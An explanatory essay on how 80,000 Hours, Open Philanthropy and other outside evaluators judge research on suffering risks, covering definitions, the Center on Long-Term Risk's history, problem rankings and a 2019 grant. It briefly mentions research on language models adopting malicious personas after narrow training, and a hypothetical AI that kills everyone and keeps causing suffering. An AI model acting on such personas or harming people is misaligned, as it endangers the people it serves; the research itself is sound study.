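# How funders and career advisers outside the field evaluate work on suffering risks

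## What are suffering risks, and who judges work on them from outside?

A suffering risk, or s-risk, is a risk that the future will contain suffering on a scale far beyond anything in the history of life on Earth. The usual examples involve technologies that do not exist yet, such as artificial minds that can feel pain or the means to settle many planets. The idea developed within effective altruism, a movement that tries to find and fund the most effective ways of helping others, mainly among longtermists, who hold that improving the far future is a key moral priority. Most longtermists worry above all about existential risks, meaning human extinction or a permanent loss of humanity's potential, while s-risk researchers worry about futures in which intelligent life survives but the result is terrible.

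*'S-risks'*, a short profile from 80,000 Hours, a non-profit that advises people on doing good through their careers, estimated that fewer than 50 people worldwide were working explicitly on the problem in 2022. People with other priorities control most of the money and career advice that the field might draw on, so their opinion of the work considerably affects whether the field grows.

### Two definitions

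Max Daniel gave the best-known definition of suffering risks (s-risks) in a 2017 conference talk, which the Center on Long-Term Risk published as *S-risks*. He sorted risks by scope (how many individuals an event affects) and severity (how bad it is for each of them). A fatal car crash is severe but narrow in scope. An s-risk ranks highest on both and would bring severe suffering "vastly exceeding all suffering that has existed on Earth so far". Tobias Baumann, a researcher in the field, sets a similar threshold in *A typology of s-risks* (2018), where the suffering would have to exceed today's by several orders of magnitude. Factory farming therefore does not qualify, although the meat industry was killing about 70 billion land animals a year by 2020 (Center on Long-Term Risk, *Beginner's guide to reducing s-risks*).

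Other writers use the term only for outcomes worse than human extinction. Liu (2024), in *S-Risks: Fates Worse Than Extinction*, describes a risk that would affect more beings than would otherwise exist and make their lives worse than not existing. 80,000 Hours reports that people who talk about s-risks often use the term this way.

The two definitions can give different results for futures that contain both happiness and suffering. Daniel imagined a universe one quarter full of suffering and three quarters full of happiness. Judged by total suffering, this is plainly an s-risk. Whether it is worse than extinction depends on whether one thinks the happiness makes up for the suffering. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Reducing Risks of Astronomical Suffering* (2016), an essay by David Althaus and Lukas Gloor, describes a more lopsided case, in which an event adds 10^25 unhappy beings to a future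 with 10^35 happy ones. There would be only one unhappy being for every ten billion happy ones, but Althaus and Gloor still count the event as an s-risk, though not as an existential risk.

How likely s-risks are depends on how they are defined. 80,000 Hours thinks it very likely that the future will contain some suffering, and possible that it will contain vastly more than Earth has seen. It also guesses that outcomes worse than extinction are much less likely than extinction itself. An outsider who calls s-risks improbable may mean only outcomes worse than extinction, and the claim does not apply to s-risks defined more broadly.

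Althaus and Gloor add that the suffering must be significant relative to the future suffering that one should expect and could do something about, a refinement outsiders rarely take up. If the future will hold an enormous amount of preventable suffering anyway, an event that only repeated Earth's historical total would not count as an s-risk. In *Tobias Baumann, Avoiding the Worst*, a review of Baumann's book on the subject, Rozas (2023) agreed with most of the book but called it problematic to define s-risks by an unprecedented total.

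### How an s-risk might come about

Baumann divides s-risks by mechanism, and 80,000 Hours takes over his scheme.

*Incidental* s-risks are by-products of some other aim. An advanced AI system might simulate huge numbers of people to predict what real people will do. If the simulated people can feel, the system would cause vast suffering, even though the simulations' only purpose is prediction.

*Agential* s-risks come from someone who means to do harm. In an escalating war between two powers with advanced technology, for example, one might threaten to bring about a worst-case outcome unless the other yields. Baumann also includes harm motivated by sadism, hatred of an outgroup or a wish for revenge.

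*Natural* s-risks can arise without a powerful agent. Wild animals on Earth suffer from hunger, disease and predation, and the same might be true on many other planets. Baumann worries least about this kind because nobody has observed life elsewhere and he sees little reason to expect a new natural source of suffering. If humans took wildlife to other planets, he would class the resulting suffering as an incidental s-risk.

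Conflict does not fit neatly into the scheme. Daniel treats it as a separate route, because two sides that both dislike suffering may still cause it while competing for resources. He thinks evil intent accounts for only a tiny part of what people should worry about. Baumann warns that all his examples together might cover only a small fraction of the real risks, just as medieval scholars could hardly have foreseen the atomic bomb. He also concedes that the field lacks clear feedback loops, so a conventional evidence-based approach does not straightforwardly apply. Outside evaluators face the same difficulty.

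### The people under review

Most public assessments concern one group, which has worked under several names. *Center on Long-Term Risk*, a wiki entry on the EA Forum, effective altruism's main discussion site, dates the group to July 2013, when it began as the Foundational Research Institute (FRI). FRI belonged to the Effective Altruism Foundation (EAF), a Swiss charity whose plans for 2020 listed earlier projects in global health, farm animal welfare, wild animal welfare and fundraising. EAF handed off its work building a German-speaking effective altruism community in 2018, moved from Berlin to London in 2019 and narrowed its focus to s-risks.

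On 6 March 2020 the staff renamed FRI the Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR) and stopped using the EAF brand. According to the announcement (Center on Long-Term Risk, 2020), the old name was "confusing and grandiose" for a small research group, and the new one leaves out the word "suffering" because academics and others outside the movement tended to associate it with direct charity or activism. EAF continued as a legal entity and ceased operations in 2025, according to CLR's *Transparency* page of October 2026, and CLR is now a charity registered in England and Wales. An assessment of "EAF" or "FRI" from 2019 is therefore largely an assessment of the organisation that became CLR.

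CLR does research, makes grants and tries to build a community of people who share its concern. In 2019, while still operating as EAF, it ran three research workshops, advised 13 people on careers or research, and made six grants worth $221,306. It left another $600,000 unspent in its fund, partly because it could not fill a grantmaking post. Its 2020 budget was $994,000 for the equivalent of 7.4 full-time staff.

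The research has since moved closer to mainstream work on AI safety. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Annual Review & Fundraiser 2025* (2025) describes experiments on how language models take on malicious personas after training on narrow examples of bad behaviour. CLR also studies "safe Pareto improvements", changes to how AI systems bargain that should leave no party worse off, whatever the bargaining would otherwise have produced. The executive director, Jesse Clifton, stepped down in January, and Mia Taylor, who had become research director, left in August. CLR took on four summer fellows from a record number of applicants and asked donors for $400,000.

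The other main group is the Center for Reducing Suffering (CRS), which Baumann co-founded. Its mission, as stated in its *s-risks Archives*, is to reduce severe suffering, taking all sentient beings into account. CRS studies the ethical views that give s-risks more weight and practical ways to reduce them, while CLR concentrates on AI. The two groups are close, and Baumann was one of CLR's five trustees in December 2021, according to an earlier version of CLR's *Transparency* page.

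### How outsiders compare problems

Effective altruists mostly choose between causes by judging their scale, tractability and neglectedness. Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of 80,000 Hours, reasons in *A 15-year search for the world's most pressing problem* that an extra person has the greatest impact on problems that are big, solvable and neglected.

- **Scale** is the size of the problem. A disease that kills a million people a year is a bigger problem than one that kills a thousand.
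- **Neglectedness** is how few resources the problem already gets. One more researcher adds 2% to a field of 50 and 0.02% to a field of 5,000.
- **Tractability** is how much progress extra work would bring. If doubling the budget would halve the deaths from one disease and barely dent those from another, the first disease is the more tractable problem.

Multiplied together, they give the good that one more person would do:

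(good done per 1% of the problem solved) × (% solved per 1% more resources) × (% more resources that one person adds)

Because the three factors are multiplied, one close to zero can make the product small even when the other two are large. Daniel made the same point to others who favor work on s-risks. He rejected the argument that preventing s-risks is the best thing to do because they are the worst risks. Their badness would be no reason to work on them if they had no chance of happening or if nobody could do anything about them.

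The field has a strong case on scale and neglectedness almost by definition, but tractability is much harder to show. Althaus and Gloor argue that creating a utopia means hitting a very small target among all possible futures, and that steering away from the very bad ones could be easier. They add that a neglected field should still have easy wins left. These are reasons to expect progress, not evidence that any has been made. Daniel claimed only that the work is "at least minimally tractable".

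The expected value of an uncertain action is the sum of the values of its possible results, each multiplied by its probability. A one-in-a-hundred chance of saving 1,000 people has an expected value of ten lives, more than the certainty of saving five. This reasoning can make a very unlikely catastrophe look important if it is bad enough, which invites comparison with Pascal's wager, the argument that hell is so bad that people should obey God however unlikely he is to exist. Daniel rejects the comparison. He says Pascal had no good grounds for thinking one kind of hell more likely than another, whereas worries about s-risks rest on scientific theories and knowledge about the world. He thinks s-risks are not much less likely than extinction caused by AI.

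An expected value also depends on how one weighs happiness against suffering. Althaus and Gloor call the amount of happiness that can make up for a given amount of suffering a "normative exchange rate". Suppose two people expect the future to hold 100 units of happiness for each unit of suffering. The one who thinks ten units of happiness outweigh one of suffering should want that future to happen, and the one who requires 1,000 should not, though they agree on every fact. People with suffering-focused ethics, the family of moral views that give preventing suffering priority over creating happiness, set the rate high, and some hold that no amount of happiness is enough.

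### The outsiders, and how far outside they are

An outsider here is someone who advises on or funds many causes and does not put s-risks first. 80,000 Hours is a clear example. It holds in *The case for reducing existential risks* that civilisation's "first priority should be to survive", and its staff came to s-risks as one of many problems to compare.

Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, is the largest funder in this part of philanthropy and supports many causes. In 2019 it awarded EAF $1 million over two years, despite some ambivalence. Among smaller funds, the Survival and Flourishing Fund had given CLR more than $1.2 million by June 2022, according to the EA Forum entry. The other outside evaluators are individual donors and critics, who mostly write on the EA Forum.

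The outside evaluators are all familiar with the field. Nick Beckstead was Open Philanthropy's program officer for effective altruism when he worked with the Effective Altruism Foundation (EAF) on guidelines for writing about the far future. His guidelines encouraged other writers to mention the beliefs and priorities of people concerned with s-risks, and EAF's encouraged its side to write about pessimistic views with more nuance. EAF expected the guidelines to raise major funders' interest in s-risks, and cited the Open Philanthropy grant in the same sentence. That grant came from people who already knew EAF well and were trying to improve relations with it.

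80,000 Hours drew on the field's own work in its profile of suffering risks. The profile uses Baumann's typology, and five of the seven items on its reading list are by Daniel, Baumann or Brian Tomasik. Althaus and Gloor credit Tomasik with essentially coining the term for these risks. Staff also move between the field and the organisations that evaluate it. Stefan Torges, another of CLR's trustees in 2021, has run Macroscopic Ventures, where he oversaw more than $20 million in AI safety grants, according to his Forethought staff page, *Stefan Torges*.

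### A small public record

These outsiders have together published very little. The 80,000 Hours topic archive for s-risks holds 11 items, compared with 46 for engineered pandemics. Nine of the 11 are podcast episodes, many of them mainly about something else, such as how to feed the world through a nuclear winter. Another is a blog post on neglected causes in general. The last is the problem profile, which Hilton wrote in September 2022. 80,000 Hours labels it "exploratory", so it is closer to a first look than to a settled institutional judgement.

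Open Philanthropy gives a reason on only one grant page, which covers a single decision from 2019. The EA Forum's *S-risk* page lists more than a hundred posts, but many are by people at CLR or CRS, including numerous notices for courses and fellowships. The outside opinions among them are scattered across donors' accounts of where they gave and arguments about whether the future will be good.

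## How does 80,000 Hours rate the problem, and what does it tell people to do?

80,000 Hours rates suffering risks "Sometimes recommended". Its one-sentence explanation is that working on them could be among the best ways of improving the long-term future, but it knows of fewer high-impact opportunities there than in its top problems. Benjamin Hilton, who wrote the profile in September 2022, labelled it "Exploratory" and put the field at fewer than 50 people.

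A month earlier, 80,000 Hours had published *Preventing an AI-related catastrophe*, which rated that problem "Recommended - highest priority" and estimated that around 300 people worldwide worked directly on it. By these figures, s-risks were at least six times more neglected, since one more person would have added over 2% to the s-risk field and about 0.3% to the AI field. If the ratings come from multiplying scale, tractability and neglectedness, 80,000 Hours must have rated AI risk more than six times as high on scale and tractability combined. Hilton gives no figure for either factor.

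The label does not show how far behind s-risks are. According to Effective Altruism Concepts' *80,000 Hours focus area recommendations*, 80,000 Hours sorted the problems it had studied into two groups in 2016. AI risk, promoting effective altruism and research on priorities were "recommended", and everything else was "sometimes recommended". The second group included health in developing countries, which 80,000 Hours judged over a thousand times less promising than AI risk. If the label worked the same way in 2022, it could apply to a problem that was nearly recommended or to one ranked far lower.

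### What Hilton argues and what he only asserts

Hilton spends most of the profile on whether enormous suffering could happen. Technologies such as AI and surveillance may concentrate power among the people who control them, possibly leading to a dictatorship that never ends. Such a regime might also learn to settle space, and if animals and digital minds matter morally, the number of victims could be astronomical. 80,000 Hours thinks humanity is "almost completely insensitive" to the welfare of animals today. Hilton names factory farming, slavery and wild animal suffering as precedents. He adds in a footnote that human extinction would not necessarily remove the danger, because an AI system that had killed everyone might go on developing technology and cause suffering to animals or digital minds.

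The precedents are the best evidence in this argument because they happened. Factory farming in particular shows that people will make billions of animals suffer as a by-product of something they want. The rest of the argument is a chain of possibilities, each depending on the one before. The argument is a reason to take the subject seriously, but it doesn't establish whether the chance of such a future is one in ten or one in a million.

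Several other claims, including those that most affect the rating, have little or no support. Hilton guesses that outcomes worse than extinction are much less likely than extinction, and gives some general reasons but no estimate. He offers no count to support the figure of fewer than 50 people. He gives the scarcity of openings as the reason for the lower rating, but does not name the openings or compare them with openings elsewhere. He explains why s-risk research might matter, but has no section on tractability and does not discuss whether any of the research has worked.

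The claim about openings is still plausible, since the Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR) took only four summer fellows in 2025 despite record applications. But if good candidates outnumber places, the field probably lacks money or experienced supervisors more than it lacks recruits. A career adviser can reasonably send most people elsewhere, while a donor might see the shortage of places as a reason to give. The 80,000 Hours rating is about the value of one more person, so it does not directly apply to one more dollar.

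### From "potential highest priority" to "emerging"

80,000 Hours asked six advisers in 2020 which problems might deserve more attention, combined their suggestions with its own ideas and posted the result on the EA Forum. If two people suggested a problem, that counted in its favour. It listed s-risks as one of 17 "potential highest priorities", problems it thought might be as pressing as its top ones but had not investigated enough to know.

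The two-sentence entry on s-risks defined an s-risk as a risk of an outcome much worse than extinction, and described research on the subject as a neglected part of global priorities research, the study of which problems matter most. The entry on the governance of outer space, in the same group, had several paragraphs and included a reply to the objection that work on it was premature. The s-risk entry recorded interest in the subject rather than the result of an investigation.

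Many of the advisers guessed that 5–20% of effective altruism's resources should go to problems the movement had historically neglected. Split evenly among the 17 potential priorities, that would be roughly 1% or less for each. 80,000 Hours did not propose an even split, but the figure gives an idea of how modest the ambition was for any one problem.

The old label was still in use in June 2022, when an editor last revised the EA Forum wiki's entry on s-risks, citing that year's version of the list. Hilton's profile followed three months later. The earlier label, "potential highest priority", was a guess about how the problem might look after more research, while "sometimes recommended" was advice on whether to work on it now, so the change was not necessarily a demotion. The definition had also changed. The 2020 list covered only outcomes worse than extinction, whereas Hilton begins with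 any event that causes vastly more suffering than Earth has seen. The EA Forum entry still gave the earlier rating in June 2026, so newcomers who start there get a more hopeful impression than 80,000 Hours now gives.

80,000 Hours rearranged its whole list on 26 June 2025. In *Updates to our list of the world's most pressing problems*, it put s-risks among its "emerging priorities", together with the moral status of digital minds and gradual disempowerment, the worry that people will cede control to AI little by little. It called these issues "currently more speculative" but thought they could become critical as AI develops. It kept s-risks as a problem in their own right but removed global priorities research, the field it had placed s-risk research under in 2020, because it no longer wanted to rank ways of solving problems alongside the problems themselves.

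A related problem did much better in the same reshuffle. 80,000 Hours had listed stable totalitarianism, the danger of a dictatorship that never falls, as an emerging challenge. It replaced that entry with a new profile on AI-enabled power grabs and placed it near the top of the list. The subject overlaps heavily with the permanent dictatorship in Hilton's profile, and 80,000 Hours describes work on it as "a completely new field with only a handful of people", so a tiny field with no record can still rank near the top. The new profile was meant to focus on the specific scenarios that 80,000 Hours thought most likely to be severe and urgent. Hilton's profile is less specific, which probably explains more of the gap in ranking than the size of the field does.

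S-risks have kept their place since then. Longterm Wiki, a site that keeps copies of the pages it cites, saved the 80,000 Hours menu on 20 March 2026 with s-risks under "Emerging challenges". In November 2026 the menu had s-risks and five other emerging problems. One saved copy of the list, from March 2026, has short descriptions of those five but not of s-risks. This is most likely a fault in the copy, which is also missing its headings.

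80,000 Hours seems to have changed little in the profile, which its archive dates to September 2022. The reading list now includes a podcast episode from November 2023, but the section headings and number of footnotes match those in the audio narration dated 16 September 2022. 80,000 Hours has moved s-risks around its list, apparently without publishing a new case for or against them, so the 2025 label seems to rest on a short, exploratory article from 2022.

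### What "emerging" commits 80,000 Hours to

In April 2025, two months before the reshuffle, 80,000 Hours decided to focus on artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match people across most kinds of intellectual work. It thought AGI by 2030 was plausible. In *We're shifting our strategic approach to focus more on AGI*, it promised to keep its existing articles online, though it might feature those on other subjects less prominently. It expected to do little or no research into careers outside AI and set a higher bar for non-AI vacancies on its job board.

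When considering new work, the staff now ask how much it would help make AI go better. Much s-risk research does well by that standard, especially CLR's work on conflict between AI systems. Research on the suffering of wild animals on other planets does much less well, as does research on whether any amount of happiness can make up for severe suffering, a question that interests the Center for Reducing Suffering (CRS). The 2025 decision made s-risk research more likely to get attention, but mostly the research that deals with AI.

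80,000 Hours commits itself to rather little by calling s-risks an "emerging" challenge. It thinks that people with the right background might do best by working on one of these challenges, but admits that it does not have well-developed career advice on all of these areas. It suggests first learning what researchers know so far, by reading the profiles or listening to the podcast, and it offers a free call with an adviser to people who are ready to change career. 80,000 Hours explains elsewhere that it is a small team, and that on many topics it can do little more than write an article or two and send readers to better-informed groups, which is how it treats s-risks.

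The position of s-risks on the 80,000 Hours problem list is a weak guide to how it ranks them. In January 2026 Small Wars Journal, a website on military affairs, reprinted the list as *What Are the Most Pressing World Problems?* (2026). S-risks fell under "Emerging Challenges", a mixed group that stood fourth of nine, behind power-seeking AI, extreme power concentration and engineered pandemics, and ahead of great power conflict, factory farming, wild animal suffering, global health and climate change. 80,000 Hours orders the list from its top priorities down to problems it thinks likely to be less pressing, but it has never said where s-risks stand within their group, so the list doesn't show that it ranks them above factory farming. It is also "pretty sure" that the exact order is wrong in some ways.

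80,000 Hours has set a reasonably high threshold for changing its overall approach, and would most likely revise its s-risks profile if developments in AI made s-risks look more urgent. A critic on the EA Forum complained that its AI strategy amounts to declaring the comparison of causes finished. Koehler, who works at 80,000 Hours, replied that people and organisations have always needed some intermediate goal to aim at in order to do good. That is a fair defence of having a strategy, but it doesn't make 80,000 Hours more likely to reassess any particular problem.

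The podcast adds little. Judging by their titles, the five episodes that 80,000 Hours has tagged with s-risks since March 2025 are all about AI. The profile's reading list includes only one episode, a 2023 interview with Jeff Sebo about digital minds.

The list is also not a fully independent opinion. 80,000 Hours says it draws mainly on researchers and advisers in effective altruism, AI and existential risk, such as the research group Forethought and the funder Coefficient Giving. If 80,000 Hours and Coefficient Giving hold similar views about s-risks, that may be because one partly relied on the other. 80,000 Hours refers people who want broader career advice to Probably Good, another careers non-profit, which appears to have published nothing about s-risks.

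### The advice for people who want to work on it

Hilton divides the possible work into narrow and broad interventions. Narrow interventions concern the safe development of particular technologies that could produce s-risks, especially very powerful AI. One example is CLR's research on how AI systems might bargain without making anyone worse off. Broad interventions improve conditions in general. Hilton's example is international cooperation, which would weaken the incentives for war, hostage-taking and torture.

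The broad route is less attractive to people who prioritize neglected problems, because diplomats and peace researchers already work on cooperation. 80,000 Hours noted in 2020 that considerable work already existed on conflict between great powers, but that peacebuilders do not always aim to reduce the chance of the very worst outcomes. Someone worried about s-risks could focus on that. The narrow route is less crowded, but it depends on guessing correctly which technology will matter and how it will work.

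Hilton says that for now, because so little is certain, people in the field mostly do research on s-risks and how to reduce them, or try to persuade others to join. 80,000 Hours thinks it "particularly important" that they understand the area well before they try to achieve substantive goals. This caution makes sense because a well-meant project might backfire. In 2021 Michael St Jules asked on the EA Forum why any particular piece of AI safety work should reduce s-risks more than it increases them, and people should be able to answer that about a project before they start it.

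Movement-building is harder to reconcile with this advice, because recruiters would be inviting people into a field that has few places for them and whose researchers are unsure what to do. A new recruit can still be valuable, for example by bringing skills the field lacks or founding a new group. Hilton does not explain why he expects more recruits to help, or how many the field could train.

On the EA Forum, a reader called Elskivi asked how to begin working on some of the less-explored problems on the list, and complained of finding hardly any material. Elskivi asked about subjects such as malevolent leaders and stable totalitarianism, but the answer also applies to s-risks. Arden Koehler of 80,000 Hours agreed that little material existed and did not expect much more soon. She advised first researching what people outside effective altruism already do on the problem, then looking for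 the most promising gaps and trying to fill one by joining an organisation, doing further research or starting a project. She warned that this may take a lot of entrepreneurial spirit and a willingness to try things that fail. Starting is somewhat easier for people drawn to s-risks, because two research groups already exist and both run introductory programmes.

The 2020 list described a similar person, someone self-motivated and creative, with a strong interest or relevant experience in the area, who might eventually have to create their own job. Even when 80,000 Hours was most encouraging about unexplored problems, its website suggested that only the 10–20% of readers best suited to such areas should explore them.

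80,000 Hours recommends many ways to reduce the risk of an AI-related catastrophe, but it thinks only some are directly relevant to s-risks. Hilton picks out two. One is studying how AI systems interact with each other and with people, including "cooperative AI", which tries to ensure that systems that look safe individually do not produce bad results together. The other is making sure that a mistake in designing or running an AI system does not lead to an extremely bad outcome.

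The difference can be large in practice. One engineer might make a chatbot refuse to explain how to build a biological weapon, while another studies what happens when two automated negotiators threaten each other and neither backs down. Both do AI safety work and only the second clearly meets Hilton's description, though neither fact shows which engineer does more good overall.

### A machine-learning graduate decides

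A graduate with a good machine learning degree who could join a mainstream AI safety team or try to become an s-risk researcher would choose mainstream safety if they simply followed the ratings. 80,000 Hours also offers more practical support for that choice. In August 2026 its index listed career reviews of technical AI safety research and machine-learning PhDs, but none of s-risk research. The nearest were general reviews of global priorities research and of investigating "a potentially pressing but unexplored global issue".

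Neglectedness, by contrast, favors the s-risk field. *How we rank the world's most pressing problems (and why)*, a chapter of 80,000 Hours' career guide, estimates that around 1,000 people work on AI alignment and control, which means making AI systems pursue the right goals and keeping them in check. If the s-risk field still has about 50 people, the graduate would add 2% to it and 0.1% to the mainstream field. That is a twentyfold advantage, up from sixfold on the 2022 figures, though Hilton's estimate of the s-risk field is now four years old.

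Whether s-risk research keeps this advantage depends on the other two factors, scale and ease of progress. Suppose the graduate thinks outcomes worse than extinction are 50 times less likely than extinction caused by AI, but ten times as bad. The expected scale of the s-risk problem is then a fifth that of AI-caused extinction. Multiplied by the twentyfold advantage, this makes a career in s-risk research four times as valuable as the mainstream job, provided that progress is equally easy in both fields. If progress on s-risks is ten times harder, the s-risk career is only 0.4 times as valuable. All these inputs are invented, and small changes would reverse the answer. 80,000 Hours has published no figures of its own for them, so the graduate cannot check its rating this way.

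Fit could easily matter more than any of this. 80,000 Hours tells readers that they may well have 100 times the impact in an opportunity that suits them better, even if it addresses a generally less pressing problem. Someone who likes open-ended theoretical questions and can work for years without feedback may do far better at s-risk research than at testing commercial models, but a graduate who needs colleagues, a clear task and visible results probably would not. The calculation above also assumes that the graduate can get one of the scarce posts where others can use the work.

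Someone unsure about the far future has another reason to favour the mainstream job. 80,000 Hours says that even if it cared only about people alive today, AI and pandemics would plausibly still be its top issues, as long as it expected transformative AGI by 2030. The same argument doesn't support s-risk research, because nearly all the victims would be beings who do not exist yet, and many would not be human. To choose that research, the graduate would have to be fairly confident that those beings matter morally.

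The two options also overlap. A safety researcher who specialises in how AI systems cooperate, threaten and bargain does work that counts as both mainstream safety and s-risk research, and gains skills that CLR could use, since its recent research includes experiments on language models. A graduate who applied to mainstream safety teams with that speciality in mind would give up little, keep the s-risk option open, and postpone the decision until they know more, as Hilton advises.

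In the meantime, the graduate can test the alternative with little commitment. According to announcements on the EA Forum, the Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR) ran summer research fellowships in 2024, 2025 and 2026, and opened a Fundamentals Program in January 2026. CRS has offered an introductory fellowship on s-risks since 2024. The graduate could also request a conversation through CLR's *Career advice* form, which includes an optional question about what the applicant expects to be the greatest source of suffering, taking the long-term future into account, and why. If the graduate makes an honest attempt to answer it and is bored or has nothing to say, the mainstream job is the better choice.

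## Why did Open Philanthropy fund the work in 2019 while saying it was ambivalent?

Open Philanthropy awarded the Effective Altruism Foundation (EAF) $1,000,000 over two years in July 2019. It said a major purpose of the grant was to bring EAF and similar groups closer to longtermists with other values. It also said it had mixed feelings about EAF's work so far, and it published no judgement on whether s-risk research was achieving anything.

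Nick Beckstead and Claire Zabel investigated the grant. Open Philanthropy's two-paragraph public explanation, *Effective Altruism Foundation — Research and Operations*, says the money was for EAF's general operations and "some aspects" of its research. *Effective Altruism Foundation plans for 2020* also lists EAF's grantmaking. Despite Open Philanthropy's doubts, the grant was large relative to EAF's budget. Spread evenly, it came to $500,000 a year, about half of the 2020 budget.

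The investigators did not write the explanation themselves. EAF staff reviewed it before publication and had a chance to object to the word "ambivalent", which stayed in. The text is probably politer than anything Open Philanthropy wrote internally, so the criticism that remained probably mattered to the people who made the decision.

### The reasons Open Philanthropy gave

Open Philanthropy began by saying that it shares the value of preventing suffering. Nearly everyone shares that value, and the disagreement is over how much weight suffering should get against happiness. The remark explains why Open Philanthropy was not hostile to EAF, but not why a funder with a programme on farm animal welfare, where results are much easier to see, should also pay for research on suffering in the far future.

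Open Philanthropy then called EAF's work speculative and suffering-focused, and concluded that people must communicate carefully about such work because it "could be counterproductive otherwise". This is a worry about harm, even from good research, whereas funders who call a project speculative usually mean that it may come to nothing. A failed study loses the funder the money spent on it, but a well-argued paper that persuades the wrong reader of the wrong thing could do far more damage.

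Open Philanthropy gave this danger as the reason for its ambivalence. It added that it felt "unambiguously positively" about some of EAF's projects, but did not name them. The most likely candidates had little to do with s-risks. EAF's fundraising among professional poker players brought in about $5.2 million for charities in 2018, about a third of it for longtermist organisations. A ballot initiative that EAF launched in Zurich led the city to raise its development aid budget from $3 million to $8 million a year. If Open Philanthropy had these projects in mind, it funded EAF just as EAF was turning away from the work Open Philanthropy liked best. *Effective Altruism Foundation plans for 2020* kept the poker fundraising going but ruled out expanding it.

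Finally, Open Philanthropy wanted to encourage EAF "and our other grantees in the space" to put more emphasis on objectives that different value systems share. Preventing a war between powerful AI systems is one such objective. People who fear extinction want to prevent it because everyone might die, and people who fear s-risks want to prevent it because one side might threaten to create vast suffering. By contrast, many longtermists would think it bad if the public were persuaded that happy lives cannot make up for miserable ones.

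Open Philanthropy classed the grant as part of its work to grow and support the effective altruism community. It could presumably have assessed EAF as an AI research group instead, since it had a separate programme on risks from advanced AI and EAF's research in 2019 was mainly about conflicts involving advanced AI systems. The classification suggests that it was mostly paying for better relations within a movement. Open Philanthropy did not mention any of EAF's findings, set a target for the grant's two years or say how it would judge the result. EAF admitted that it had fallen short of its own goals for written research that year.

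Good Ventures, the foundation of Open Philanthropy's main funders, Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, posted a shorter notice of the same grant. It repeated the sentence about shared objectives but left out Open Philanthropy's ambivalence and its warning about communication. Anyone who read only that notice would think Open Philanthropy supported the work without reservations.

### Why pessimism about the future could be dangerous

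Open Philanthropy did not explain how the work might be counterproductive, but EAF already had. *EAF's Guidelines for Discussing Astronomical Stakes* (Vollmer, Torges and colleagues, 2019) describes a worry about readers who conclude that the future will be bad overall, and who therefore have a reason to prefer that humanity not survive. Most of them will do nothing about it, but a few might welcome extinction, obstruct the people trying to prevent it, or try to cause it.

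EAF thought that the danger came from three beliefs held together, which it called "NNT":

- **Negative future.** On its current path, civilisation will probably produce more bad than good.
- **Naive consequentialist unilateralism.** People should always do whatever has the highest expected value by their own lights, even against common-sense moral rules and the views of most other people.
- **Taking ideas seriously.** It is good to take one's explicit beliefs literally and look for creative, unconventional ways of acting on them.

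Each belief is fairly harmless without the others. A pessimist who respects other people's wishes may just write a book about their views. A unilateralist who expects a wonderful future has no reason to want it to end. But someone who holds all three beliefs might decide they have a duty to end the world. EAF claimed that the combination greatly increases the risk of harm, though not that it always leads to harm, and it knew of no actual case of violence.

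Vollmer and colleagues then asked which of the three beliefs EAF could do something about. EAF already argued against the second. The third is a core idea of effective altruism, and EAF did not want to discourage it in general. That left the first, so EAF proposed to do less to spread pessimism about the future while continuing to oppose naive unilateralism. The choice is understandable, but whether the future will contain more bad than good is a serious question, and fewer people will read the pessimists' case even if it is partly right.

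EAF gave three reasons for accepting this drawback. First, promoting the combination could harm people with other values, who want the future to happen. Second, it could harm EAF's own cause, because attempts to cause extinction would very probably fail or backfire and might well increase suffering. For example, a war that killed billions could leave the survivors under a brutal regime. Even being suspected of such views could shut EAF's side out of work on AI alignment. Third, EAF expected cooperation to bring benefits such as joint retreats with leading alignment researchers, advice from senior people and "increased access to large donors".

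The argument relies on the same reasoning that makes s-risks seem important. Very few people would hold all three beliefs and act on them, but the harm could be enormous. Anyone who thinks that unlikely catastrophes deserve attention because of their size has to take this one seriously too. It is harder to say how much self-censorship the argument justifies, and EAF did not estimate how many dangerous readers its articles might create.

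### What each side asked of its writers

EAF first wrote its guidelines in March 2019. In response, Beckstead wrote a matching set, *Guidelines for Discussing Longtermism and Existential Risks* (last updated 3 July 2019), for people who write about longtermism from other points of view. EAF had some influence on what he asked for. Beckstead (2019) bolded the recommendation to mention, where appropriate, ideas for reducing astronomical harms because it was "of special importance to EAF".

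The two sets compare as follows.

| | EAF's guidelines | Beckstead's guidelines |
|---|---|---|
| Intended writers | People who write from a suffering-focused point of view | Other longtermists, mainly in effective altruism organisations |
| The future | Discuss practical ways to reduce s-risks without mentioning how the future could be bad overall | Acknowledge that the future could contain great suffering even if humanity survives |
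| Moral views | Go beyond academic norms to include some of the best arguments against one's own position | Point out assumptions that suffering-focused readers might reject |
| Extreme outcomes | Add context to vivid descriptions of suffering | Mention ways to reduce astronomical harms, if the audience might be receptive |
| Conflict between cooperation and honesty | Choose honesty | Choose the truth |

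EAF's requests covered nearly all public communication, including personal blogs, social media, talks, meetups and scholarly publications. Vollmer and colleagues told writers to imagine their least sophisticated reader and to consider how ideas get distorted as people repeat them. They encouraged writers to reconsider publishing any text whose core made causing extinction seem praiseworthy or drew attention to destroying the world as an option. Writers could still circulate such a text privately among researchers, and EAF said it had raised awareness of s-risks that way.

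EAF also suggested literature for balance, without asking anyone to pretend to agree with it. It listed Beckstead's doctoral thesis for the case that the far future matters overwhelmingly, along with essays on why the future might be good. It mentioned that most researchers on its own side expect the future to be good.

Beckstead mainly asked his side to add points to their writing. He asked them not to leave readers thinking that longtermism is only about extinction, or that the future is bound to be nearly ideal if humanity survives. If an argument depends on happy future lives being very valuable, or on future lives being good on average, he wanted the writer to say so. He also said that anyone writing a foundational book on longtermism should consider asking someone familiar with the s-risk perspective for comments.

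Beckstead recommended discussing ways to reduce astronomical harms only if the writer was comfortable doing so and thought it plausibly helpful, the audience might be receptive, and the writer followed EAF's guidelines. He told writers not to cite work that did not merit it, or present ideas as more plausible than they believed. A writer who found s-risks far-fetched could barely mention them and still follow the guidelines in good conscience.

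80,000 Hours, Open Philanthropy, the Centre for Effective Altruism, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and the Center for Applied Rationality all endorsed Beckstead's guidelines. So did the philosophers Nick Bostrom, Will MacAskill and Toby Ord, and the researcher Carl Shulman. EAF had also hoped to reach two Oxford research institutes, the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) and the Global Priorities Institute (GPI). Neither institute is listed as an endorser, though Bostrom directed FHI.

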